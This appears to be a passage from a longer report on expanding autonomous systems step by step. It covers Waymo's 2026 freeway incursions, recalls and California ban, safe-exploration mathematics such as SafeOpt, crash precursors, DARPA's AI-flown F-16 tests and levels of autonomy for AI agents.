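
Waymo was more cautious about who could ride than about where and when the cars drove. Customers had to opt in, and the company admitted them gradually. Service ran 24 hours a day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A spokesperson later told FOX 11 that Waymo had no limits on which Los Angeles freeway routes its cars could take. Waymo also extended its Bay Area territory to San Jose on the day of the launch. It could have started with one freeway, or with only daytime trips, since road crews often close lanes at night.

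### The evidence at launch

Waymo told the public more about its preparations than about their results. Its launch announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, cited "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests and "comprehensive testing", but did not give the exact mileage, the number of crashes, or how many construction zones the cars had passed.

Dangerous events are so rare on freeways that even millions of miles contain few examples of each kind. Waymo therefore created more of them, including crashes and system failures, on closed courses and in simulation, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Engineers staged an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes. According to Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports*, they could then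 replay an event in simulation many times with small changes. They also made one of a car's two computers fail to check that the other could drive it to an exit. At a press briefing, Waymo showed video of its cars coping with flooding, animals and other vehicles that were hydroplaning.

Pierre Kreitmann, a senior Waymo engineer, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. He said Waymo had studied all such cases and "made sure the Waymo driver can handle them all" (Axios, *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*, 2025). A year later, California banned the cars from its freeways over two incidents, one involving construction and the other the police.

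Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, was more doubtful at the time, warning that miles driven at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

### What the tests could have shown

Nearly two years of employee rides were good evidence about routine driving. If the cars had merged badly once every few thousand miles, employees would have seen it repeatedly.

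Construction zones are common enough to test but rare enough to leave real doubt. Suppose the cars had driven 3 million freeway miles before the launch, had met an active lane closure once every 10,000 miles, and had never entered one. That would be 300 closures without a failure. By the rule of three, the cars could still fail at up to 1 percent of closures:

3 / 300 = 0.01

If the public service then drove 50,000 freeway miles a day, its cars would meet five closures a day. At a 1 percent failure rate, one of them would enter a closure about every 20 days. Waymo could therefore have had no incursions before launch and frequent ones afterwards.

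A closed course can provide many more closures, because anyone can put out cones. The difficulty is variety. If closures differ in only ten ways, each either present or absent (a sign at the ramp, a gap between cones, a police car, and so on), there are 1,024 combinations:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

Simulation can cover them all only if engineers think of the ten features and simulate them realistically. So none of these methods could justify the assurance that the cars could handle every case.

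### Thirteen incursions in spring 2026

Waymo describes what happened next in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the federal form on which it reported the recall:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more incursions of the same kind in Phoenix |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings, at which it restricts freeway driving until it has put operational fixes in place |
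| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes where construction is under way |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until engineers find and address the causes |
| June 1 | The Safety Board asks for more information |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo begins to install new software |
| June 25 | The cars begin to return to freeways |
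| June 29 | All cars able to drive themselves without a specialist have the new software |

The number of incursions may be higher than 13, because the committee also considered "other events" in May that Waymo does not describe in the report.

A passenger posted an account of one ride on May 19, reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). The passenger said the car drove through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and described feeling "utterly helpless".

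The Phoenix cars had failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp. Waymo responded with operational changes to improve "awareness and response to freeway closures". Because those closures were planned in advance, Waymo could have kept its cars away from them without improving the software. The Bay Area cars failed differently. According to Waymo, they put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

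If the first of these causes is right, a test with cones alone might not have exposed the fault. The car might stay clear of the cones on an empty road but drive between them when it had something else to avoid. Engineers would have had to test both hazards together to find the fault.

The April fix was therefore too narrow, or at least did not prevent the same danger from arising in another way. The AW609's manufacturer had made a similar mistake after the first rotor strike.

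After the May incursions, Waymo stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, SFist (2026) reported. It did so voluntarily.

### The June remedy

The recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems, the ones that could drive on freeways without a specialist. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, since they shared the same software. No car had to go to a dealer.

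The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there, which fits the passenger's account of a car speeding away from the police. Waymo changed its operations too, so that it could identify planned construction zones better and remote staff could give more help to a car that had entered one.

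Slowing down is a useful backup because it reduces the harm if the car recognises a construction zone too late. But a car that detects no sign of the zone will keep driving at full speed unless the remote staff notice.

Waymo filed the first version of the recall report with NHTSA on June 17, describing the remedy in one sentence and promising an update. It listed the improvements in the July version, but did not explain in either version how it tested them, what result it required, or how many construction zones the new software had passed.

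Press accounts put the return to freeways about a month later than the recall report does. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29, and Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. Both dates could be right if Waymo first resumed freeway driving without public riders, as in 2024, and then reopened freeways to customers in late July.

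### Floodwater and the second recall

Waymo also had to narrow its operating limits because of floods. On April 20, the day the Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incursions, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed, but still drove in, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

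The sensors worked here, but the software responded wrongly to the information they provided. This failure raises doubts about the assurances Waymo gave the previous November, when it showed reporters a video of its cars handling a flood during a freeway test. A car that passes that test can still fail on a different road, in deeper water or at another speed.

Waymo had no software fix ready, so on the same day it used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the places and times in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo was still developing the final remedy on May 11, when the federal regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

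Tighter weather limits work immediately, even if no one fully understands the fault, but they depend on Waymo predicting where water will collect. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas, which suggests that the first limits were not strict enough.

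A robotaxi can more easily avoid a construction zone that a road agency has announced than a lane that a crew closes after a crash. Waymo avoided both by taking its cars off freeways altogether.

### Back on freeways, and off again

By November 2026, Waymo was offering freeway rides in Austin as well as the four areas SFist had listed in May, so it had apparently expanded freeway service after the spring incursions.

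On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

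California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day. The order became public on November 17.

News reports called this Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. The recall report also includes a restriction in April, which makes this the third time in seven months that the company had limited freeway driving because of construction zones.

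### Was the remedy ready?

The new software had been on freeways for 133 days when the three cars entered the closure in Burlingame. A few months without an incursion had already proved to be poor evidence of safety, because the public service had run for 150 days before the first incursion in the recall report.

A rough calculation shows how little the second quiet period could establish. The spring incursions happened on three different nights or days within 187 days of the public launch, or once every 62 days. This counts dates instead of cars, because cars with the same software don't fail independently. If the remedy had done nothing, Waymo should have expected about 2.1 such dates in the next 133 days:

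133 / 62.3 ≈ 2.1

The chance of having no more than one would then be:

e^(−2.1) × (1 + 2.1) ≈ 0.38

Even if the remedy did nothing, Waymo had about a 38 percent chance of doing as well as it did. If the count starts when riders returned in late July, the chance is slightly over half. The remedy may well have helped, especially if the cars were driving more freeway miles by then, but the public record isn't enough to confirm it. Sataua reports that the DMV also told Fortune that Waymo's cars had continued to enter construction zones after the corrective actions, but the DMV didn't say whether it knew of other cases.

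Waymo had not published a cause for the November incursions. The remedy may have corrected the fault from May, and the Burlingame cars may have had a different one. If so, engineers had tested the new software too narrowly, against only the failures they already knew. If the fault was the same, they had not tested it enough even against those. Waymo's operational changes also failed to keep three cars out of a single closure, although how far apart they arrived is not public.

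The traffic break on Interstate 280 exposed another gap. Waymo's recall report describes a better response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but no account of the incident places it in one, so that improvement may not have applied. Waymo had worked with the highway patrol before the launch, and Kreitmann had named police activity as one of the hazards.

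Waymo most likely approved the return to freeways on too little evidence about construction zones. The failure recurred within five months, and Waymo has published no test results suggesting this was bad luck. The schedule alone does not prove that Waymo rushed, since its engineers had four weeks between the May incursions and the first installation of the new software, and they could have done much of the testing in simulation.

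### An "imminent hazard" without a collision

The DMV judged Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited repeated entries into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment, and the corrective actions that followed the incidents of May 18. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports.

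Both descriptions can be accurate, because a hazard can exist before it hurts anyone. An incursion is a precursor, a measurable warning sign before a failure, like the G650's two harmless rolls before the crash at Roswell.

Three harmless incursions also say little about the next one. If each had a 60 percent chance of ending in a collision, all three would still end safely about 6 percent of the time:

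0.4³ = 0.064

Even if none of the 16 incursions listed for 2026 ended in a collision, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 17 percent per incursion. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can brake for people and trucks they detect. But even a 1 or 2 percent risk would be serious where people are working on foot beside fast-moving cars.

Waymo's description of the incursions as "isolated" would be easier to judge if the company had published how many closures its cars passed correctly. Three incursions would be alarming if the cars had encountered 300 closures, but might be better than human drivers manage if they had encountered 300,000. People also drive into construction zones, and the DMV has not published a comparison with human drivers.

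Keeping Waymos off freeways also carries risks. Some riders will take a human-driven car instead, and others will travel farther on city streets, which have more deaths per mile than freeways. Given Waymo's low crash rates on city streets, these risks are a real argument against a long ban.

The DMV still has the stronger case. It had to decide whether a known fault had persisted after a correction, which the fleet's average crash rate could not show. The Burlingame incursions were direct evidence that something close to that fault had persisted. The restriction was also fairly narrow. Waymo kept its city service, whereas in 2023 the DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless driving.

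### Conditions for a return

Potter reports that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards before the DMV lifts its restriction. The DMV has not published a number of test miles, a failure rate or a deadline that would define "reliably". Waymo said it was working with state officials to resume service, but as of early December 2026 there were no public reports that it had done so.

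To make a convincing case for returning to freeways, Waymo should first explain what caused the incursions of April, May and November together, including why the June remedy did not prevent the last ones. It should then reproduce each failure with the software the cars were running at the time, and show that the new version avoids it. If the old software passes the reconstruction, the reconstruction has left out whatever caused the failure, as the AW609's simulator did.

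The next requirement is a count of closures. Suppose the public service would again meet five a day, or 1,825 a year, and regulators would accept at most one incursion a year. By the rule of three, Waymo would need this many closures without a failure:

3 × 1,825 = 5,475

The service would take three years to encounter that many closures by chance, but test cars with specialists on board could look for them. If 12 cars each passed ten closures a night, they would reach the total in 46 nights. Evidence about construction zones is therefore much easier to collect than evidence about deaths. The closures would have to be at many different sites, and Waymo would have to count each case in which the car would have entered the zone if a specialist had not taken over.

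These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator might reasonably demand more or less. But both sides should agree on them before the tests, as Waymo's reviewers do with their targets. The same agreement could set the conditions for another withdrawal. For example, if one car entered a closure, Waymo would immediately take all the others off that freeway, rather than let a second and third make the same mistake.

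The DMV's order forces Waymo to go back more than one stage in California. It restricts the company's driverless-testing permit as well as its permit to carry the public, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't restart with driverless rides for employees only, which is how it began in Phoenix in 2024. It has to collect its first new evidence on the state's freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

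## When does success at one step make the next step safe?

One successful step makes the next one safe only if the danger cannot grow too much between them. A crew that has flown safely at 400 knots and moves to 410 is assuming that the extra 10 knots cannot use up its whole safety margin. Making this assumption precise gives a rule for how large a step can be.

### The bounded-change assumption

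Let x be an operating condition, such as a speed, and let f(x) be the safety margin there. The system is safe as long as f(x) is not below zero. The assumption is that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of change in the conditions:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between conditions x and x′. Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity. Even if the margin falls at the full rate L, it stays at or above zero until the system has moved further than f(x)/L, so every condition within that distance of x is safe.

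Suppose a team measures a margin of 0.30 at 50 units and knows that L is 0.02:

0.30 / 0.02 = 15

The team can go to 65. There it measures a margin of 0.12, which allows it to go another 6 units, to 71. The margin has fallen by only 0.012 per unit so far, and a straight line through the two readings would reach zero at 75. The rule limits the team to 71 because the margin might start to fall faster.

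Measurements also contain errors. If y is the measured margin and the error is never larger than E, the true margin is at least y − E, and the safe distance shrinks to:

(y − E) / L

If readings can be off by up to 0.05, the first step shortens from 15 units to 12.5, and a reading of 0.12 allows a step of 3.5 units instead of 6.

If the margin keeps falling by 0.012 per unit and the measurements are perfect, the steps get smaller (15, 6, 2.4 and so on) and approach the true limit of 75 without passing it. A team that has to allow for an error of 0.05 will stop at about 71, even if its readings are exact.

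The rule fails if L is too small. If the margin falls by 0.04 per unit beyond 65, it reaches zero at 68, and a team that goes straight to 71 has passed the limit. Neither earlier reading would have revealed this. Past measurements can prove that L is too small, but not that it is large enough for untested conditions.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system without trying any setting whose result would fall below a safety threshold, h. One of the paper's examples is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful.

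SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements by assuming that similar settings give similar results. For each setting, the model gives a best estimate, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is small near settings the algorithm has already tried. SafeOpt combines them into a confidence interval:

μ(x) ± √β × σ(x)

A larger β makes the interval wider and the algorithm more cautious. Each round has four steps:

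1. Update the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x in the set has a lower confidence bound of at least h + L × d(x, x′).
2. Find the settings in the safe set that could enlarge it. These are the ones that would clear at least one new setting if their true value were as high as the upper confidence bound.
3. Find the settings in the safe set that could still be the best.
4. From these two groups, try the setting with the widest confidence interval, then update the model.

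Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach. The algorithm cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it may miss a better setting on the other side.

The proof assumes that the user knows L and starts with settings known to be safe. It also assumes limits on the measurement noise and on the function's "norm", a measure of how complicated the function is. Each trial must also leave the system unchanged. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal injuries, so a bad choice by the algorithm could not hurt an animal.

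Users often skip part of the calculation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb for the width of the confidence interval, such as two standard deviations on each side, so the guarantee no longer held. In their simulations of SafeOpt, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried something unsafe with such a shortcut, and none did with a correctly calculated interval. But the correct calculation requires the norm, which they argue nobody can yet derive from realistic knowledge of a system. When they entered too small a norm, 1,338 runs tried something unsafe.

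Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed a version that uses only L and the largest possible measurement error to decide which settings are safe, as in the worked example above. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor statistical model can waste trials without making them unsafe.

### An experiment on a real car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues extended this version to handle several safety limits at once and tested it on a self-driving Opel Astra (*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, 2025). The car drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour while the algorithm adjusted its steering controller. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and, after a simulated sideways disturbance, turn no faster than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. The second limit was needed because a controller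 that follows curves closely can start to oscillate on a straight.

The algorithm first adjusted one steering parameter over 15 trials and improved the car's path-following score by 70 percent. It then adjusted three parameters over 13 trials and improved the score by 28 percent from that run's starting point. The car broke neither limit.

The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware, but 28 trials are too few to establish how often it would fail. In the team's simulations, a version of SafeOpt also broke no limits, so these results don't show that the new method was safer. A communication fault sent the algorithm some false readings. If the errors in those readings were larger than the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer applied.

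The guarantee also depends on L, which the engineers estimated from simulations and experience. A simulator can miss the effect that matters, as the AW609's did. Estimating L from real trials is circular, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, because those trials already have to be safe. Engineers could choose a very large L to be on the safe side, but *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a worst-case L is usually so large that it prevents expansion. In the worked example, an L of 0.2 would cut the first step from 15 units to 1.5.

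*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes successful uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotor drones and walking robots. It also describes a test in which wrong model settings led to safety violations. According to Menn and colleagues, that test involved a race car and only one parameter.

A more recent extension, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), covers more kinds of measurement noise. It uses the norm instead of L, but the norm is also hard to know. These methods are also limited to a few parameters, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). A robotaxi's surroundings vary in far more ways.

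### Five conditions for a useful step

Few flight-test teams or robotaxi companies calculate an L, but they make a similar assumption whenever they treat one success as a reason to go further. For that reasoning to work, five conditions have to hold:

1. **A meaningful distance between conditions.** There has to be a way to tell a small step from a large one.
2. **A precursor that worsens before failure.** The margin has to shrink measurably while the system is still safe.
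3. **Quick measurement.** The team has to know the margin before it takes the next step.
4. **A way back to safety.** The system has to be able to retreat if the margin turns out smaller than expected.
5. **A system that stays the same between steps.** Otherwise, the last measurement describes something that no longer exists.

### Distance between conditions

Flight-test teams can measure speed in knots and make the next increment as small as they like. For airliners, they also have some protection against a sudden drop in the margin, because the US flutter rule reproduced by CustomsMobile forbids a large and rapid loss of damping as the aircraft approaches its demonstrated dive speed. In effect, this limits L near the edge. But a change in the aircraft's shape, like the AW609's new tail, has no obvious size in any unit.

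Some of a robotaxi's operating conditions, such as speed, rainfall and the number of pedestrians, have natural scales, but the type of road doesn't. Freeways have different rules about where a car can stop, and they have ramp closures and police traffic breaks that the car may never have encountered on city streets. An operator could call the distance between a street and a freeway "1", but would have no basis for saying how much the margin could fall over that distance.

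The operator can make the change smaller by driving on fast main roads first, then on one quiet stretch of freeway. This separates the effect of speed from the effects of merging and traffic. But the first closed freeway lane is still a new situation, however small the steps before it.

Adding more cars on the same roads is a different kind of step, and past success supports it more directly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before its risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every possible failure probability as equally likely. After n trips without a mishap, the chance that the next m trips are also free of mishaps is:

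(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 safe trips, this gives a 91 percent chance of completing 100 more safely, but a 50 percent chance of completing another 1,000. A fleet ten times as large would complete those 100 trips in a tenth of the time, so a company that expands quickly has less time before it needs new evidence.

Bishop and colleagues replace the arbitrary starting assumption with conservative Bayesian inference. Their model still treats trips as independent, with the same probability of failure on each. That assumption is more realistic for a metro train or a mining truck on a closed site than for a car on public roads, and the model doesn't support moving that car to a new type of road.

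### Near misses as precursors

In flutter tests, damping usually falls as the aircraft approaches the dangerous speed, although some kinds of flutter appear abruptly. Testers still have to measure damping when a flight is free of flutter, because an aircraft above its critical speed may not flutter until a gust or control movement sets it off, according to Kitplanes. A robotaxi trip without a crash is similarly poor evidence of the safety margin, so researchers look for events that are more common than crashes and might warn of them.

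Near misses are an obvious candidate. Researchers often measure them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a count of near misses is not enough to estimate how likely a crash is. Researchers can estimate this with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

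*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a version that counts events with a time to collision below some threshold, u. Under the usual formula, the share of those events that end in a collision is:

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how spread out the near misses are, and ξ describes how quickly the most severe ones become rarer. Suppose u is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds:

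| ξ | Predicted share that are collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
| −0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | About 1 in 150 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.09, so sampling error alone could move the prediction from one row to the next. As with damping, a small error in the data can cause a large error in the prediction when the curve extends far beyond the data.

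Some evidence supports the method. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression, a more common statistical technique. Researchers have also used it with automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But predictions that are more accurate than those from regression can still be too rough to justify a new step, especially on a type of road that was not in the data.

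### Hard braking

Hard braking is easier to record than a near miss because it requires data from only one vehicle. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as reported crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and lanes.

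One busy freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had over 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for California freeways. Hard-braking data can help road agencies find dangerous places.

The relationship varied greatly between the two states, however. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70 percent more crashes in Virginia but only 5 percent more in California. It also varied by road type:

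| Road type | Hard braking per mile, California | Crashes per million miles, California | Hard braking per mile, Virginia | Crashes per million miles, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 0.03 | 7.54 | 0.02 | 6.82 |
| Main roads | 0.03 | 7.03 | 0.03 | 8.14 |
| Freeways | 0.003 | 5.07 | 0.003 | 2.11 |

California's freeways had a tenth of the hard braking of its local roads but two-thirds of the crash rate. Suppose an analyst knew the figures for local roads and assumed that each hard-braking event on a freeway meant the same risk:

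7.54 × (0.003 / 0.03) ≈ 0.75 crashes per million miles

The actual rate was nearly seven times as high. Li and colleagues avoided this error because they had freeway crash data. A company taking driverless cars onto freeways for the first time has no such data for its own cars.

Li and colleagues also compared places rather than drivers, and they used hard-braking data from a recent month but crash data going back years. So their results don't show that a robotaxi becomes safer when it brakes hard less often. In Waymo's simulated pedestrian scenarios, engineers judged a new release more cautious partly because it braked harder.

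A more basic problem is that a car brakes only for hazards it recognises. A robotaxi that drives smoothly between cones into a closed lane may record no hard braking, and no near miss unless a worker or vehicle is close by. Li and colleagues cite a useful test for any precursor. It should have similar causes to the crashes it is meant to predict, and it should occur more often where those crashes are more frequent.

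For construction zones, a better precursor might be the distance at which the car first recognises a closure. A car at 65 miles per hour needs about 60 metres to stop under firm braking. If it recognises well-marked closures at 200 metres but poorly marked ones at only 90, engineers can see the margin shrinking before a car enters a closed lane. They would still get no warning about a closure with some feature that the tests left out.

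### Measuring before the next step

A flutter test team can estimate damping within minutes and decide whether to fly the next test point. Menn and colleagues had a new measurement after each lap. Robotaxi companies can count near misses and late recognitions almost as quickly, but their most direct measure of safety, the rate of serious crashes, takes millions of miles of driving to estimate.

The bounded-change rule shows why this matters. In the earlier example, a fleet with 5 million freeway miles and no serious crashes could still have a true rate of 0.6 per million miles. If its limit is the human benchmark for city streets, 0.21, the margin left after allowing for error is negative:

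0.21 − 0.6 = −0.39

The company could not clear any step under the rule using crash data alone. It has to rely on measurements it can collect faster, and its case can be no stronger than the evidence linking those measurements to crashes.

### A way back to safety

SafeOpt assumes that a bad trial leaves the system unchanged, but in practice it can destroy the system. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) addresses part of this problem with a method that explores only conditions the system can reach and return from.

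Test pilots can usually stop flutter by slowing down, but only if they react before the structure breaks, and NASA's test wing broke in about two seconds. Recovery also depends on altitude. A pilot at high altitude can often recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the G650's crew was too close to the ground.

A robotaxi has an advantage over an aircraft because it can usually slow down or stop. But stopping in a freeway lane creates another danger, and pulling over made a pedestrian's injuries worse in Cruise's 2023 crash. The operator can also withdraw the whole fleet from a road, as Waymo has done several times. This protects later passengers but is too slow to help a car that is already among roadworkers.

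### Keeping the system the same

An aircraft's structure usually changes little between test points, but its software, fuel load and equipment can change. Unnoticed damage can also alter the aircraft during a flight, as happened to P-FLEX. Robotaxi software changes much more often. Roads change too, so a street that was easy yesterday may have a lane closure today.

The original form of SafeOpt doesn't account for changes in the system. It assumes one fixed function, so its safe set can grow but never shrink. When an operator's cars and roads keep changing, each clearance needs a rule that specifies which changes to the software, vehicle or road cancel it and which tests the operator must then repeat. The X-29 team followed the same principle when it rechecked loads after a control-software update.

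## How has AI been given more autonomy step by step so far?

Developers have already applied flight-test methods to one AI system, a machine-learning pilot that flew a fighter jet in mock dogfights in 2022 and 2023. They started in simulation, kept human pilots aboard the jet and moved towards riskier manoeuvres in stages. Software agents have gained autonomy less formally, often because a user grew comfortable with them and changed a setting.

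### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the work under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The programme started with close-range combat, or dogfighting, because human pilots must master it before they attempt missions such as escorting other aircraft, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). In the AlphaDogfight Trials, teams' programs flew simulated fights against each other, expert human pilots and simpler opponents that DARPA supplied. In August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

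In the next stage, developers loaded their software into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two human pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first test of its kind. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks in which the aircraft flew nose to nose. They came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was the closing speed, the pilots were little more than a second from a collision:

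2,000 feet / 1,760 feet per second ≈ 1.1 seconds

Defensive manoeuvres are a sensible place to start, because the human pilot of the pursuing jet can break off if the software behaves unexpectedly. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft have to turn away correctly, and there is much less time to fix a mistake.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. According to Flying magazine, engineers updated the control laws overnight and flew them the next morning. By the X-29 team's standard, these changes should have invalidated much of the earlier evidence.

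The aircraft's safety trip system, which returns control to the pilots when the aircraft goes beyond set limits, made the pace more reasonable. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with letting the team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The earlier flights were evidence mainly about the airframe, the trip limits and the pilots' ability to take over, which stayed much the same, and were weaker evidence about the newest agent. The trip system, like the simple backup Zhao and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars, works only against dangers it can detect.

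The X-62A was also tested in a narrow range of conditions. It did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Success against one cooperative F-16 over a test range is weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy who hides, jams radar and ignores safety rules.

### Combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

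Later programmes have added some of what the X-62A left out. The Swedish manufacturer Saab announced the first test flights of an AI pilot called Centaur in June 2025, according to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*. In 2026 the US Air Force and DARPA flew an AI-controlled F-16 under the VENOM programme, which uses standard fleet aircraft. DARPA reports that the team automated the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. Much of what the Air Force knows about the ordinary F-16 should therefore still apply.

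Uncrewed combat aircraft fly without safety pilots. Two US prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, though a first flight is far easier for the software than a dogfight. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28, developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after a human operator authorised the shot. A team can accept more risk with these aircraft because a crash on an empty test range doesn't kill a crew. But nobody can take over from the cockpit, so operators depend on a radio link or the aircraft's own fallback.

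### Five dimensions of a software agent's autonomy

An AI agent's delegated autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Developers and users can widen it in at least five ways:

| Dimension | Narrower | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Reads files | Edits files, runs commands, uses passwords |
| Length of unsupervised work | Stops after each action | Works for hours |
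| Reversibility of actions | Drafts an email | Sends it |
| Access to live systems | Works on a copy of a database | Works on the real one |
| Number of agents | Works alone | Directs a team of other agents |

A cautious company could raise limits on working time and the number of agents gradually, for example from ten minutes to twenty or from two agents to four. The other dimensions involve jumps, such as going from drafting an email to sending it, with no step in between. A robotaxi's move from city streets to freeways is a similar jump.

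The dimensions also interact. An agent can do more harm in five seconds on a live payment system than in five hours on a copy of it. As in flight testing, widening several dimensions at once makes the cause of a problem harder to find.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. They regard autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every action.

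Their five levels depend on the user's role. They illustrate them with an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI:

| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent summarises reports while the user analyses data |
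| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | The user comments on the plan and the agent revises it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | The user provides a password and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The user receives a finished report |

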